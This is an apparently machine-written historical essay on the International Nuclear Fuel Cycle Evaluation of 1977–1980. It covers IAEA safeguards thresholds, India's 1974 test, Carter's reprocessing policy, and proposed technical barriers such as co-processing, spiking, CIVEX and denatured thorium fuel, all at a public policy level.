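# The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (1977–1980) and its verdict on technical fixes for proliferation

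## Civilian nuclear fuel, weapons material and the path to the 1977 evaluation

The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) was a study of civilian nuclear power and the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States proposed it, and 66 countries and five international organisations carried it out between October 1977 and February 1980. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work, supplied the secretariat and some of the expertise. The participants had to judge whether engineers and governments could arrange nuclear power so that having reactors brought a country no closer to a bomb. They found that technical changes can do a good deal to prevent theft but little to stop a government that has decided to build weapons. A similar question now arises with AI models, whose developers try to build protections against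 misuse into the models themselves.

### The fuel cycle and its two sensitive steps

The fuel cycle is the chain of industrial steps that takes uranium from the mine to the reactor and on to storage or disposal. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of the isotope uranium-238 (isotopes are atoms of one element that differ in mass). About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the lighter isotope that keeps the chain reaction going in most reactors. A mill extracts an oxide concentrate from the ore, a conversion plant turns the concentrate into a gas, and an enrichment plant uses the small difference in mass between the isotopes to raise the share of uranium-235. Ordinary light-water reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Reactors that use heavy water, in which a heavier isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen, can run on natural uranium without enrichment.

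A fabrication plant then presses the uranium, now an oxide again, into pellets, seals the pellets in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into assemblies. During an assembly's few years in the reactor, uranium-235 splits and gives off heat, while some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, which can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. The spent fuel is intensely radioactive, and roughly 1 per cent of it is plutonium. After it cools in a pond, the operator can either dispose of it or reprocess it. In a once-through cycle, the fuel goes into storage and eventually into the ground, with the plutonium still inside. In reprocessing, a plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it in acid and chemically separates the uranium and the plutonium so that both can go back into reactors. The plutonium can be mixed with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel for ordinary reactors, or it can fuel a fast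 breeder, a reactor that makes more plutonium than it consumes.

Most of this chain is of little direct use to a weapon-maker. The exceptions are enrichment and reprocessing. The machines that enrich uranium to 4 per cent can also enrich it to 90 per cent if the operator keeps feeding the product back through them, and reaching 4 per cent takes more than half of the total separating effort. Plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with fission products so radioactive that nobody can work on it without heavy shielding and remote handling, and reprocessing removes those products. The Commission of the European Communities' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) therefore counts enrichment and reprocessing plants among the "sensitive" installations, together with plants that make mixed-oxide fuel, which use plutonium that has already been separated.

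In the 1970s reprocessing seemed likely to become routine. Since the 1950s many national programmes had assumed that breeders and other advanced reactors would eventually replace existing ones, and that large-scale reprocessing would supply the new reactors with plutonium. The booklet *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983) describes INFCE as an evaluation of those assumptions.

### Diversion by a state and theft by a group

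Proliferation means that an additional state acquires nuclear weapons. It can do so by diversion, in which the state removes nuclear material from declared peaceful use. Theft is the seizure of such material by a non-state group. People often confuse diversion and theft because both can involve the same plutonium, but defending against them is very different. Thieves have to get past the guards, carry off dangerous material and work on it in hiding, whereas a government owns or regulates the plant, commands the guards and can falsify the records.

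Only an insider with authority could use most of the concealment methods described in the IAEA's safeguards glossary. A state might overstate its shipments or its waste, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, tamper with the inspectors' cameras, or borrow material from another plant for the length of an inspection. It might take enough material for a bomb at once ("abrupt" diversion) or remove small amounts over an accounting period ("protracted" diversion). It could also avoid diversion altogether, for example by building a second, undeclared set of plants. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977), a study for the US Congress, likewise treats states and non-state actors separately, giving the "non-state adversary" its own chapter and set of countermeasures.

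Governments could choose from several kinds of remedy. A technical measure changes a material, process or plant to make weapons use harder, for instance by leaving plutonium mixed with something else. An institutional measure is a rule or organisation that governs who may own, run or receive sensitive plants and materials. One example is a multinational reprocessing plant. In nuclear matters, "safeguards" means only the accounting, inspection and surveillance that the IAEA uses to detect diversion by a state. Guarding the material against thieves is called physical protection, and each government is responsible for it on its own territory.

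Safeguards give warning but do not physically stop anyone. The IAEA has no enforcement powers. Its governing board can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, cut off assistance and ask for supplied materials back, but the deterrent rests mostly on what other governments do once they know. Inspections also did not cover every plant. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but any member can leave on three months' notice. States outside the treaty might have some plants under inspection and others not. At the end of 1982 the IAEA counted four such countries with unsafeguarded plants: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

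### Significant quantities and timely detection

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how quickly they must detect the loss. For the amount, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is larger than the critical mass, the minimum for an explosive chain reaction, because it allows for losses in manufacture. For the timing, the IAEA estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The values below come from the IAEA's glossary.

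| Starting material | One significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal or high enriched uranium metal (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of either, including mixed-oxide fuel | the same | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material inside irradiated fuel | the same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (as in about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months |

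These conversion times assume that a state has already built every plant it needs, rehearsed the processes with dummy components, and manufactured and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. They also exclude transport of the material and final assembly. A government with a few years to prepare could meet those conditions, but a gang of thieves seldom would.

Timely detection means discovering a diversion before the material has been made into a weapon, and early enough for other governments to act. The IAEA therefore aims for detection times of the same order as the conversion times, by which it means within a factor of three. An advisory group proposed these figures in 1977, the year INFCE began. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* stresses that the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements.

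The table also shows why so much of the argument about fuel cycles centred on reprocessing. A state that seizes plutonium still in spent fuel has one to three months of work ahead. If the plutonium has already been separated, the work takes only weeks, or days if it is in metal form.

Reprocessing also makes the inspector's job harder. A light-water reactor's plutonium is contained in fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, and each assembly holds at most about half a significant quantity. Cameras can monitor a storage pond, and an inspector who reviews the film every two or three months will detect a missing assembly within the time allowed. A reprocessing plant handles plutonium in liquids and powders, which have to be measured. According to the IAEA's 1983 booklet, measurements were generally uncertain by about 1 per cent of the amount measured. If a plant processed 800 kg of plutonium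 between two stocktakings, the uncertainty would be about 8 kg, so a whole significant quantity could go missing within the normal measurement error.

More frequent stocktaking would help, but a proper inventory requires shutting down the process and cleaning out the equipment, which alone often takes longer than the seven to ten days in question. Few operators would accept more than one or two inventories a year, so safeguards also have to rely on seals, cameras and continuous surveillance. In 1983 this was still mostly a future problem, because the largest plants handling weapons-usable material were in countries that already had nuclear weapons, and none of those plants was under safeguards. The IAEA could still meet the goal of a single significant quantity at all but one of the smaller plants it inspected, though sometimes with difficulty.

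### India's test of 1974

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. According to the Nuclear Museum, most of the weapons-grade plutonium for the test came from CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor in 1955, and the United States provided the heavy water under Atoms for Peace, its programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. CIRUS started up in July 1960. India also had a reprocessing plant at Trombay.

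India had not signed the NPT, and the device contained no material under IAEA safeguards, so India had not needed to evade inspectors. But when the United States agreed to provide the heavy water in 1956, India promised to use it for research into, and use of, atomic energy for peaceful purposes. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable from the day of the test, recalled that Washington had told India in writing in 1970 that it did not consider nuclear explosives, whatever their purpose, to be covered by those words. India disagreed, and the National Security Archive notes that it had also insisted in its dealings with Canada on freedom to use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. Schneider also reviewed Indian officials' past statements about their plans and found "no dissimulation" in them.

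The suppliers had seen the danger and objected. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, shows that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had personally warned India against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In February 1972 State Department analysts predicted the legal argument that India would make. That August American intelligence analysts put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even", and thought it could produce a device within a year of deciding, perhaps within days. After the test Canada cut off reactor fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union took its place as supplier.

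India's quarrel with its suppliers was about what the words meant and hardly about missing material, though better accounting might still have helped. But Canada's own Atomic Energy Control Board had said in 1972, as Schneider reported, that someone could easily divert enough material and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

The Indian case is more limited evidence about nuclear power than people sometimes suggest, because the plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that generated no electricity, and not from a power programme. The case alarmed suppliers because the ingredients were so ordinary: a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a promise of peaceful use. Several suppliers were then arranging to sell reprocessing or enrichment technology to more countries. The rise in the price of oil had also led many people to expect nuclear power to spread quickly, although it did not. The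 supplier governments met in London and agreed informally to attach further conditions to their nuclear exports. Their customers had no part in writing those conditions, and the interests of sellers and buyers began to diverge.

### Carter's proposal and the allies

Jimmy Carter made nuclear proliferation a theme of his US presidential campaign. *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977-1981* (Martinez, 2002) quotes his May 1976 warning that by 1990 the developing countries alone would produce enough plutonium for 3,000 Hiroshima-size bombs a year. His predecessor, Gerald Ford, moved in the same direction in October 1976, when he announced that the government would no longer take the recovery of plutonium from spent fuel for granted.

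Carter went further on 7 April 1977. His *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (Carter, 1977) set out seven decisions, beginning with an indefinite deferral of commercial reprocessing in the United States. He also put off the commercial breeder, continued the embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and shifted research money to fuel cycles that give no direct access to weapons-usable material. To make these decisions easier to accept for countries that bought their fuel abroad, he offered more enrichment capacity and guaranteed supply contracts. The international evaluation came last, as one of several things the United States would "explore". It would aim to develop alternative fuel cycles, along with arrangements to assure access to fuel and to storage for spent fuel.

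The proposal rested at least partly on the technical idea that the spread of reactors would matter less if engineers could find a way to run them without producing separated plutonium. *PRC Meeting on Response* (Nye and Mink, 1977), a State Department memorandum from March, prepared the deputy secretary for a meeting about American agencies' differences, including how much emphasis the planned evaluation should give to domestic reprocessing. Critics in Congress doubted the whole approach. Senator Pete Domenici argued that denying other countries equipment and technology would "at most only delay" the spread of weapons.

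Abroad, the difficulty was energy. Carter conceded in his April statement that many countries saw nuclear power as their only real chance that century to depend less on foreign oil, while the United States had coal. A country with little coal or uranium of its own had good reason to want the plutonium in its spent fuel, which it could reuse as fuel. Japan had planned on reprocessing and was determined to keep access to it. In 1977 the Commission of the European Communities sent member governments papers on reprocessing and fast breeders, the technologies Carter had just put off. The United States and West Germany quarrelled openly over exports. GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents, names proliferation as the main point of contention between Carter and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, whose government had approved the export of nuclear technology worth more than 10 billion US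 dollars to Brazil over American objections.

Carter took the proposal to the summit of seven leading industrial countries in London on 7 and 8 May 1977. They accepted it "in principle", as the Commission of the European Communities put it, and ordered a two-month preliminary study that would also set terms of reference for the longer evaluation. Carter (1977) remarked in *International Economic Summit Meeting Exchange With Reporters* that even this small group included countries inside and outside the NPT, and countries with and without nuclear weapons. Two weeks later, he said in a speech at the University of Notre Dame that the United States was trying to reduce the danger "even at the risk of some friction with our friends".

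Historians and contemporaries have read the American policy in opposite ways. Martinez sees a turn from quiet coalition-building to a public, moralising stand. Resources' *Limiting Nuclear Proliferation*, written soon after INFCE's first meeting, takes the evaluation as a sign of a shift to multilateral cooperation and incentives. Both readings have some merit, because Washington took a public stand and pursued cooperation at the same time. On 10 March 1978, five months into a study that was supposed to start without preconditions, Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required the renegotiation of existing supply agreements. Countries that depended on American fuel had to conduct the technical discussion with that law in mind.

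### The Washington conference and the eight working groups

Delegations from 40 countries and four international organisations met in Washington on 19–21 October 1977 to set up the evaluation. They agreed that INFCE was to be "a technical and analytical study and not a negotiation". Governments would receive the results and could use them to shape their energy policies and in later talks on trade and safeguards, but would not be bound by them. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, by Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions, gives the fullest short account.

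The delegates also promised to respect each country's choices and not to disturb national fuel-cycle policies, existing contracts or cooperation agreements, provided that agreed safeguards applied. Carter's April statement had made alternative fuel cycles the first aim of the evaluation. In the October communiqué, the participants committed themselves more broadly to minimising the danger of proliferation without jeopardising energy supplies or the development of nuclear power, and to giving special consideration to the needs of developing countries. Governments that were building reprocessing plants could readily accept these terms.

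The work went to eight groups. Countries volunteered to chair them.

| Working group | Subject | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Availability of fuel and heavy water | Canada, Egypt, India |
| 2 | Availability of enrichment | France, West Germany, Iran |
| 3 | Assurances of long-term supply, consistent with non-proliferation | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| 4 | Reprocessing, plutonium handling and recycling | Japan, United Kingdom |
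| 5 | Fast breeders | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
| 6 | Management of spent fuel | Argentina, Spain |
| 7 | Waste management and disposal | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| 8 | Advanced fuel cycles and reactor concepts | South Korea, Romania, United States |

Working Group 8, which the United States co-chaired, studied the alternative fuel cycles that Carter had asked for. Three of the groups dealt with security of supply, the main worry of the importing countries. No group dealt solely with safeguards. Countries volunteered to chair the groups, so a country with a stake in a technology could lead the inquiry into it, as Japan did on reprocessing. India, whose nuclear test was a major reason for the evaluation, helped lead the group on fuel and heavy water.

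The 22 co-chairs formed the Technical Coordinating Committee, which coordinated the groups and wrote the overall summary. At its first meeting, the committee elected Abram Chayes, an American law professor who had presided over the Washington conference, as temporary chairman, and it reconfirmed him at each later meeting. The United States also had to explain INFCE to countries that bought nuclear technology but did not sell it. On 3 November 1977, Joseph Nye, the State Department official in charge of non-proliferation policy, met 19 representatives at the United Nations, most of them from developing countries, to explain its purpose. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* records that the visit also let them voice their concerns.

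The evaluation grew well beyond its founding membership, and by the end 66 countries and five international organisations had taken part. The full list, printed by the Commission of the European Communities, includes all four countries that the IAEA later named as running unsafeguarded plants, but not China, which had nuclear weapons. Skjoldebrand counts 134 meetings of the working groups between 1977 and 1979, nine of the coordinating committee, and two plenary conferences, the first in November 1978 and the second in Vienna on 25–27 February 1980. The IAEA reproduced about 25,000 pages of reports.

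*INFCE and US non-proliferation policy*, a 1980 article in *Energy Policy*, gives different figures. Its abstract says the eight groups held 61 meetings, with 519 experts from 46 countries and five international organisations. Neither source explains the difference. The higher total of meetings may include those of subgroups, and perhaps only 46 of the 66 member countries sent experts to the working groups, but these are guesses. Skjoldebrand thought the number of experts very hard to estimate and gave only the length of the IAEA's mailing list, which had 700 names.

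## The technical fixes examined from 1977 to 1979

Most reprocessing plants of the 1970s used a method called Purex, which derived almost entirely from the American weapons programme and produces separate, exceptionally pure streams of uranium and plutonium. Reactor fuel does not need plutonium that pure. Fuel makers dilute it with uranium anyway, and a fast breeder can tolerate some radioactive waste in it too. For engineers who wanted to keep reprocessing without producing bomb material, the obvious first step was therefore to leave some of the uranium or waste in the plutonium.

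Hanrahan (1980), in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, a memorandum to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists the technical measures the evaluation examined: co-location, co-conversion, co-processing, denaturing, pre-irradiation, spiking, partial processing and physical barriers, along with lower enrichment for research reactors and better safeguards. Hanrahan calls these measures familiar, and some were over thirty years old. Abbott, Bartine and Burns (1978), in *Interim Assessment of the Denatured 233U Fuel Cycle*, recall that in the mid-1940s a committee including Robert Oppenheimer had suggested denaturing reactor fuel and confining the most sensitive work to special "nuclear energy arenas". The committee's main proposal was an international authority, and it saw both measures as aids to that authority.

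Two American government reports from 1979 assess most of the list. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Nuclear Reactor Options to Reduce the Risk of Proliferation*, and the U.S. Department of Energy published its *First Annual Report on Nuclear Non-Proliferation*. The department was running the Nonproliferation Alternative Systems Assessment Program (NASAP), a domestic study that also supplied material to INFCE. NASAP judged each route to a weapon by the resources it needs, the time it takes and the risk of detection. These criteria are sensible, but a measure that does well on all three against a thief can still do badly against a government.

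### Co-processing and co-conversion

Co-processing changes the chemistry inside the reprocessing plant so that the plutonium is never fully separated from the uranium. In *Coprocessing*, Pobereskin, Kok and Madia (1978) analysed a version that recovers all the actinides (the group of heavy elements that includes uranium and plutonium) as one product, and found that "a simple modification of the Purex process" would achieve this. GAO also thought co-processing feasible, but noted that nobody had tested it enough in pilot plants to justify designing large ones.

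Co-processing protects plutonium by making it bulkier to remove. The U.S. Department of Energy estimated that anyone who wanted a given quantity of plutonium would have to take 7 to 20 times as much material if the plutonium was mixed with uranium. If the mixture were one-tenth plutonium, a dilution the department thought might be feasible for storing and shipping the feedstock of light-water reactor fuel, a thief would have to take 80 kg of heavy metal to get one significant quantity (8 kg) of plutonium. The following weights for other materials in the fuel cycle are calculated the same way, using the department's figures for their plutonium content.

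| Material | Share of plutonium | Heavy metal that contains 8 kg of plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 100% | 8 kg |
| Co-processed product in the example | 10% | 80 kg |
| Fresh mixed-oxide fuel for light-water reactors | 3–5.5% | about 145–270 kg |
| Spent fuel | under 1% | over 800 kg |

A thief needs a vehicle and probably some help to move 80 kg, and then a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. GAO thought this processing might be beyond terrorists' capabilities. Co-processing therefore gives some protection against theft without making the material much more dangerous for workers.

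A government that diverts plutonium does not have to carry anything past a guard, and it already has the chemical plant. GAO pointed out that marginal adjustments to the operating conditions could make a co-processing plant produce pure plutonium. Pobereskin and colleagues found that a simple modification turns Purex into co-processing, so a simple modification can presumably turn it back. Diluting the plutonium also adds no time on the IAEA's scale, because the agency's figure of one to three weeks for unirradiated compounds applies whether or not the plutonium is mixed with uranium.

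Diluting plutonium makes its removal easier to detect with cameras and monitored doorways, because anyone taking 8 kg of plutonium must move 80 kg of mixture. The U.S. Department of Energy therefore counted the extra bulk as an aid to detection. But dilution does not make material accounting more accurate. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium in 8,000 kg of mixture between stocktakings, measurement error can still hide the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. An operator could remove that amount gradually through the plant's own pipes, without taking it through a monitored doorway.

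Nearly all such processes can yield clean plutonium if the operator reruns the material or changes the controls, but the department said that careful design can make these changes harder to carry out and easier to notice. Against a state, co-processing therefore offers at most a warning, since inspectors may see that the operator is running the plant differently.

Co-conversion mixes the uranium and plutonium one step later than co-processing. A Purex plant produces plutonium as a nitrate solution, which a further plant turns into the oxide powder used to make fuel. In co-conversion, the operator blends uranium and plutonium solutions before this step, so the powder is already a mixture before it is stored or shipped. The reprocessing plant can stay as it is, which makes co-conversion less disruptive than co-processing. It is probably almost as useful against theft, because a store or a shipment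 is an easier target than a tank inside a shielded building. It is weaker against diversion by the owner, who can still draw off pure plutonium upstream of the blending point.

### Spiking, pre-irradiation and partial processing

Fresh plutonium fuel is also easy to handle, even when diluted. A small amount of shielding stops most of the plutonium's radiation, so people can work with it using fairly crude precautions. Spent fuel's radiation protects it much better, and several proposals were meant to give fresh fuel some of the same protection.

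Partial processing, which the U.S. Department of Energy calls co-decontamination, removes only some of the fission products and leaves the rest with the uranium and plutonium. Spiking removes nearly all of the fission products, then mixes one or more of them back in or adds an outside radiation source, such as cobalt-60. Pre-irradiation briefly irradiates the finished fuel assembly so that it is radioactive when it leaves for the power station. GAO treats all three as forms of spiking, whereas INFCE's overview lists them separately.

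The important practical difference is when the protection starts. With partial processing, the material is dangerously radioactive from the reprocessing plant onwards, so the fuel factory must work by remote control behind shielding. Pre-irradiation avoids this requirement but leaves the powder and pellets unprotected, two of the forms in which the department thought a subnational group might seize plutonium.

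GAO judged that spiking would significantly reduce the chance of terrorists diverting plutonium for a weapon, because anyone who tried to separate the contaminant would be exposed to its radiation. But a government could do the work in a heavily shielded facility, which a country that reprocesses its own fuel already has. Based on the IAEA's figures, a state would probably need one to three months, rather than the one to three weeks it needs now, if spiked fuel were as hard to process as spent fuel. That estimate probably overstates the protection, since the radiation fades and a government could wait.

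These techniques also cost more than co-processing. The U.S. Department of Energy expected all of them to make the fuel cycle more expensive and to raise important safety and health questions. Existing power stations receive fresh fuel that workers can approach, and they would need a way to receive fuel that workers cannot. The department did not know how leftover fission products would behave when the plant converted its solutions to oxide. It also found that some contaminants that suit a breeder would degrade fuel for ordinary reactors, although cobalt-60 still looked usable. It was unclear whether anyone could produce enough of the other proposed additives.

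Spiking also makes the accounts harder for inspectors to check, because they have to weigh containers, take samples and read serial numbers through the same shielding that keeps thieves out. In partial compensation, strongly radioactive material is easier to find once it has gone missing, and *Technology of Nuclear Fuel Cycles Pertinent to Material Diversion* (Starr, Cohen and colleagues, 1978) includes ease of detection in its list of barriers. This trade-off is good if the worry is theft by a gang but poor if the worry is a government, because the safeguards system depends on finding discrepancies in the accounts, and a search is of little use on the territory of the state that took the material.

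### What Working Group 4 had in front of it

Within INFCE, proposals of this kind went to Sub-Group B of Working Group 4, on reprocessing. The sub-group dealt with the management and recycling of plutonium, and the last of its eleven tasks covered alternatives to standard reprocessing. INFCE's *Record of the fourth meeting of sub-group B, Vienna, 20-21 September 1978* (1978) shows these alternatives on the agenda. Four months later, INFCE's *Progress Report on the Work of Sub-Group B* (1979) listed the papers members had considered on the subject: a paper of definitions from the secretariat, a Belgian paper on possible improvements to the reference fuel cycle, and five papers from the American delegation, numbered 38, 39, 40, 43 and 87, "mainly relating to co-processing and spiking".

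The sub-group drew its "base case", a description of normal practice, from West German and French papers on storing plutonium, a West German paper on converting plutonium nitrate to oxide, a Belgian paper on fuel fabrication and a Japanese paper on the reactor. These delegations were describing the existing technology in detail and had no particular reason to propose departures from it. The United States, which had deferred commercial reprocessing at home, supplied most of the arguments for changing the chemistry.

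By the end of January 1979 the sub-group had finished discussing these alternatives and had asked the secretariat to draft the passage on them. It was still assessing, in joint sessions with Sub-Group A, how far they would hinder a state seeking weapons. This may have been only a division of labour.

The American delegation explained its reasoning more clearly in a paper it presented to Working Groups 5 and 8 in Vienna in September 1978, which the U.S. Department of Energy printed in shortened form. The paper uses the once-through cycle as the standard of comparison because that cycle never contains material that someone could use directly in a weapon. Recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors, by contrast, could put hundreds of thousands of kilograms of readily accessible plutonium into international commerce by 2000. The department thought that the danger would fall significantly only if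 technical measures, safeguards and institutions were all greatly strengthened together. On this view, co-processing and spiking were a second-best option that would improve a cycle the United States preferred other countries not to adopt.

### CIVEX

The most ambitious proposal came from people who wanted reprocessing and breeder reactors to go ahead. On 27 February 1978, representatives of the Electric Power Research Institute, the research arm of the American electricity utilities, proposed a replacement for Purex that they called CIVEX. GAO quotes their claim that with CIVEX "at no time and in no place is there pure, weapons-usable plutonium".

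CIVEX combines co-processing with a form of partial processing. The fullest popular account is the policy analyst Milton Copulos's 1978 paper for the Heritage Foundation, *CIVEX Fuel Cycle*, subtitled "The Solution to Nuclear Proliferation". As he describes it, the plant would keep the mixture at roughly four parts uranium to one part plutonium at every stage and leave in enough fission products to make unshielded handling fatal. At that ratio, 8 kg of plutonium comes in 40 kg of heavy metal, so the dilution is weaker than in the earlier example and protection depends more on the radiation. Machines would do everything behind thick concrete. The designers would also leave out the space and equipment needed for further purification, so an owner who wanted pure plutonium would have to rebuild part of an already heavily contaminated building. Copulos cited an experimental breeder in Idaho, which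 had reprocessed its own fuel remotely, as evidence that such a plant could run.

The institute set out its design criteria when it briefed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that December. Starr and colleagues give five:

- The plant never contains pure fissionable material.
- Purifying the product is as complex as purifying stored spent fuel.
- Purifying it takes about as long as it would from stored spent fuel.
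- Modifying the plant is not the most attractive way to get pure material.
- The probability of detecting a diversion is very high.

Two of these deliberately use spent fuel as the benchmark, and the fourth just as deliberately makes a comparison with other routes. CIVEX was meant to leave a country that reprocesses no closer to a bomb than a country that only has spent fuel in a pond. This aim is much more modest, and more defensible, than the one in the Heritage Foundation's subtitle.

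The supporters said that a successful terrorist diversion would be virtually out of the question, and that a government would need four to five months to get weapons material from a CIVEX plant because it would have to restructure the equipment. GAO agreed that this would be a significant improvement over Purex but made two objections. First, laboratories had proved the individual features, but nobody had run the steps together in one plant, and the institute itself put commercial use at least ten years away. Second, a state could still obtain weapons material by altering or rebuilding parts of the process. The U.S. Department of Energy was less enthusiastic, calling CIVEX "a concept and not a specific process" and saying that more work was needed even to define how effective its protections would be.

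The four to five months are the time needed to convert the CIVEX plant itself, starting from a decision to do so. A better-prepared government, such as the IAEA's conversion times assume, could have a separate facility ready for the CIVEX product, and the difficulty of rebuilding the commercial plant would then matter little. The Heritage Foundation paper allows for something close to this, since it presents CIVEX as a defence against "sudden diversion", which it distinguishes from a carefully planned weapons programme. It also grants that a country with a conventional reprocessing plant could purify CIVEX fuel, but adds that such a country would have no need to.

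If a state makes plutonium independently of the civilian fuel cycle, that cycle cannot fairly be blamed, but redesigning it can also do only a limited amount to prevent proliferation. GAO lists other ways to get material, including purpose-built production plants and research reactors, and notes that Carter's policy assumed diversion from commercial power was at least as likely as any of them. At the December briefing, Starr and colleagues argued that the threat from existing small laboratories did not depend on commercial activities. They had an interest in saying so because their members owned those activities, but India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a research reactor, supported their argument.

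### Denatured uranium and the Oak Ridge study

Denaturing dilutes a weapons-usable isotope of uranium with enough uranium-238 to make the fuel much harder to misuse. Ordinary low-enriched fuel already works this way. The isotopes are chemically almost identical, so separating them takes an enrichment plant, whereas plutonium and uranium are different elements that a chemical process can always separate, however thoroughly they are mixed.

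There is no equivalent for plutonium from reactors. The U.S. Department of Energy presumed that all of it was usable in weapons once separated from other materials. Hanrahan reports INFCE's view that commercial-grade plutonium was unattractive to a weapon-maker compared with plutonium made for the purpose, but adds that the US government had declared it usable and that no other nuclear-weapon state had disputed this. People who wanted to recycle fuel and denature it needed another fissile material, so they turned to thorium, a common metal that absorbs neutrons in a reactor and becomes uranium-233, a good reactor fuel. *Thorium Cycles and Proliferation* (1979) reports that people who expected a uranium shortage built breeders if they trusted plutonium and took a new interest in thorium if they did not.

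Pure uranium-233 is comparable to plutonium as a weapons material, so it has to be diluted, or "denatured", with uranium-238. Designers must choose a limit for the concentration of uranium-233. For uranium-235, the usual limit is 20 per cent, below which the IAEA's estimate of the time needed to turn the material into weapon components lengthens to months. Fuel below that limit can still be enriched for weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy calculated that a state starting from 20 per cent fuel would need only about a fifth as much enrichment work to reach weapons grade as one starting from ordinary reactor fuel. A lower limit increases the enrichment work needed but requires adding more uranium-238.

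Denaturing has a drawback because reactors make plutonium from uranium-238. The more uranium-238 the fuel contains, the more plutonium there is in the spent fuel. According to GAO, denaturing reduces access to weapons material at the front end of the fuel cycle, but such material is still present at the back end. A state with a reprocessing plant and no enrichment plant cannot easily isolate the uranium-233, but it can extract the plutonium by the usual chemical methods.

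The study by Abbott and colleagues, led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory with contributions from several other laboratories and a reactor manufacturer, starts from this problem. It examines denatured fuel in various reactors, including light-water, heavy-water, gas-cooled and fast breeder designs, as part of a larger system. Power stations in many countries would run on denatured or low-enriched uranium. A few secure "energy centers" would support them by reprocessing fuel and housing special plutonium-fuelled reactors, called transmuters, which would use up plutonium while turning thorium into uranium-233. The centres would denature that uranium and could then send it out as fuel.

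On paper, this is the strongest of the technical schemes against a state that has only power stations. Such a state never receives fuel it can purify by chemistry. It does hold spent fuel until the fuel is returned, but that fuel is radioactive enough to deter thieves and slow a government down. The host of the energy centre, however, has separated plutonium and concentrated uranium-233 on its own soil. The scheme therefore works only if the world can agree on who the hosts are and what controls they accept. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that "no purely technological fix" is possible, and say that every serious study since the 1940s has come to the same conclusion.

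Denatured uranium from the thorium cycle also contains a little uranium-232, whose radiation makes heavy shielding necessary. GAO counts this as a further deterrent to diversion. Starr and colleagues regard it as a serious nuisance for anyone recycling the fuel but not an effective deterrent to a national weapons programme. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because GAO says the hazard applies only to people working without heavy shielding, which a national programme would have.

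The United States had some experience with thorium, including tests in three commercial power stations, but a thorium industry would need its own mines, mills, fuel factories and reprocessing plants. The shielding would make fabrication and reprocessing more complicated than with uranium and plutonium. GAO believed that the added uranium would also degrade a reactor's performance, and said that the best mixture was not yet known. A thorium reactor has to start on some other fissile fuel, and the most efficient choice is uranium enriched to about 93 per cent, which is itself weapons material. Starr and colleagues added that thorium is unattractive without recycling, so a country could not adopt it to avoid reprocessing. Hanrahan's summary puts commercial thorium cycles after 2000.

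The enrichment barrier was also likely to weaken. In 1979 only a few countries could enrich uranium, and the security of denatured fuel depended on that. GAO warned that simpler and cheaper methods could enable many more countries to recover uranium-233 from denatured fuel. The gas centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, was the closest of these methods to ordinary commercial use, and a small group of centrifuges can start work before a large plant is built.

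### Co-location, physical barriers and the Battelle study

The remaining measures change the site rather than the material. Co-location puts sensitive plants, such as those for enrichment, reprocessing and fuel fabrication, inside one guarded complex. This requires no new chemistry and clearly reduces the risk of theft, because weapons-usable material no longer travels by road between the plants, and a convoy is probably the easiest part of the fuel cycle to attack.

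Whether co-location hinders a state from developing nuclear weapons depends almost entirely on who controls the complex. GAO thought the proliferation risk would fall if an international body ran it or if it stood in a country that already had nuclear weapons. If the government of a state without nuclear weapons controlled it, everything a weapons programme could need would be on one site. In either case, power stations and their spent fuel would still be spread around the world. GAO considered co-location possible in theory but left open whether it was politically practical, because nobody had settled how many centres there should be, what each should contain, who should own them or where they should go.

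The usefulness of physical barriers also depends on who controls the plant. Starr and colleagues mention walls that isolate the material, "hardening" of the plant, guards, and a single monitored point through which all fuel enters and leaves. Most of these stop outsiders and reduce safety only a little, but a government that owns the plant can open the walls itself. The single monitored point also helps inspectors by giving them one place to watch.

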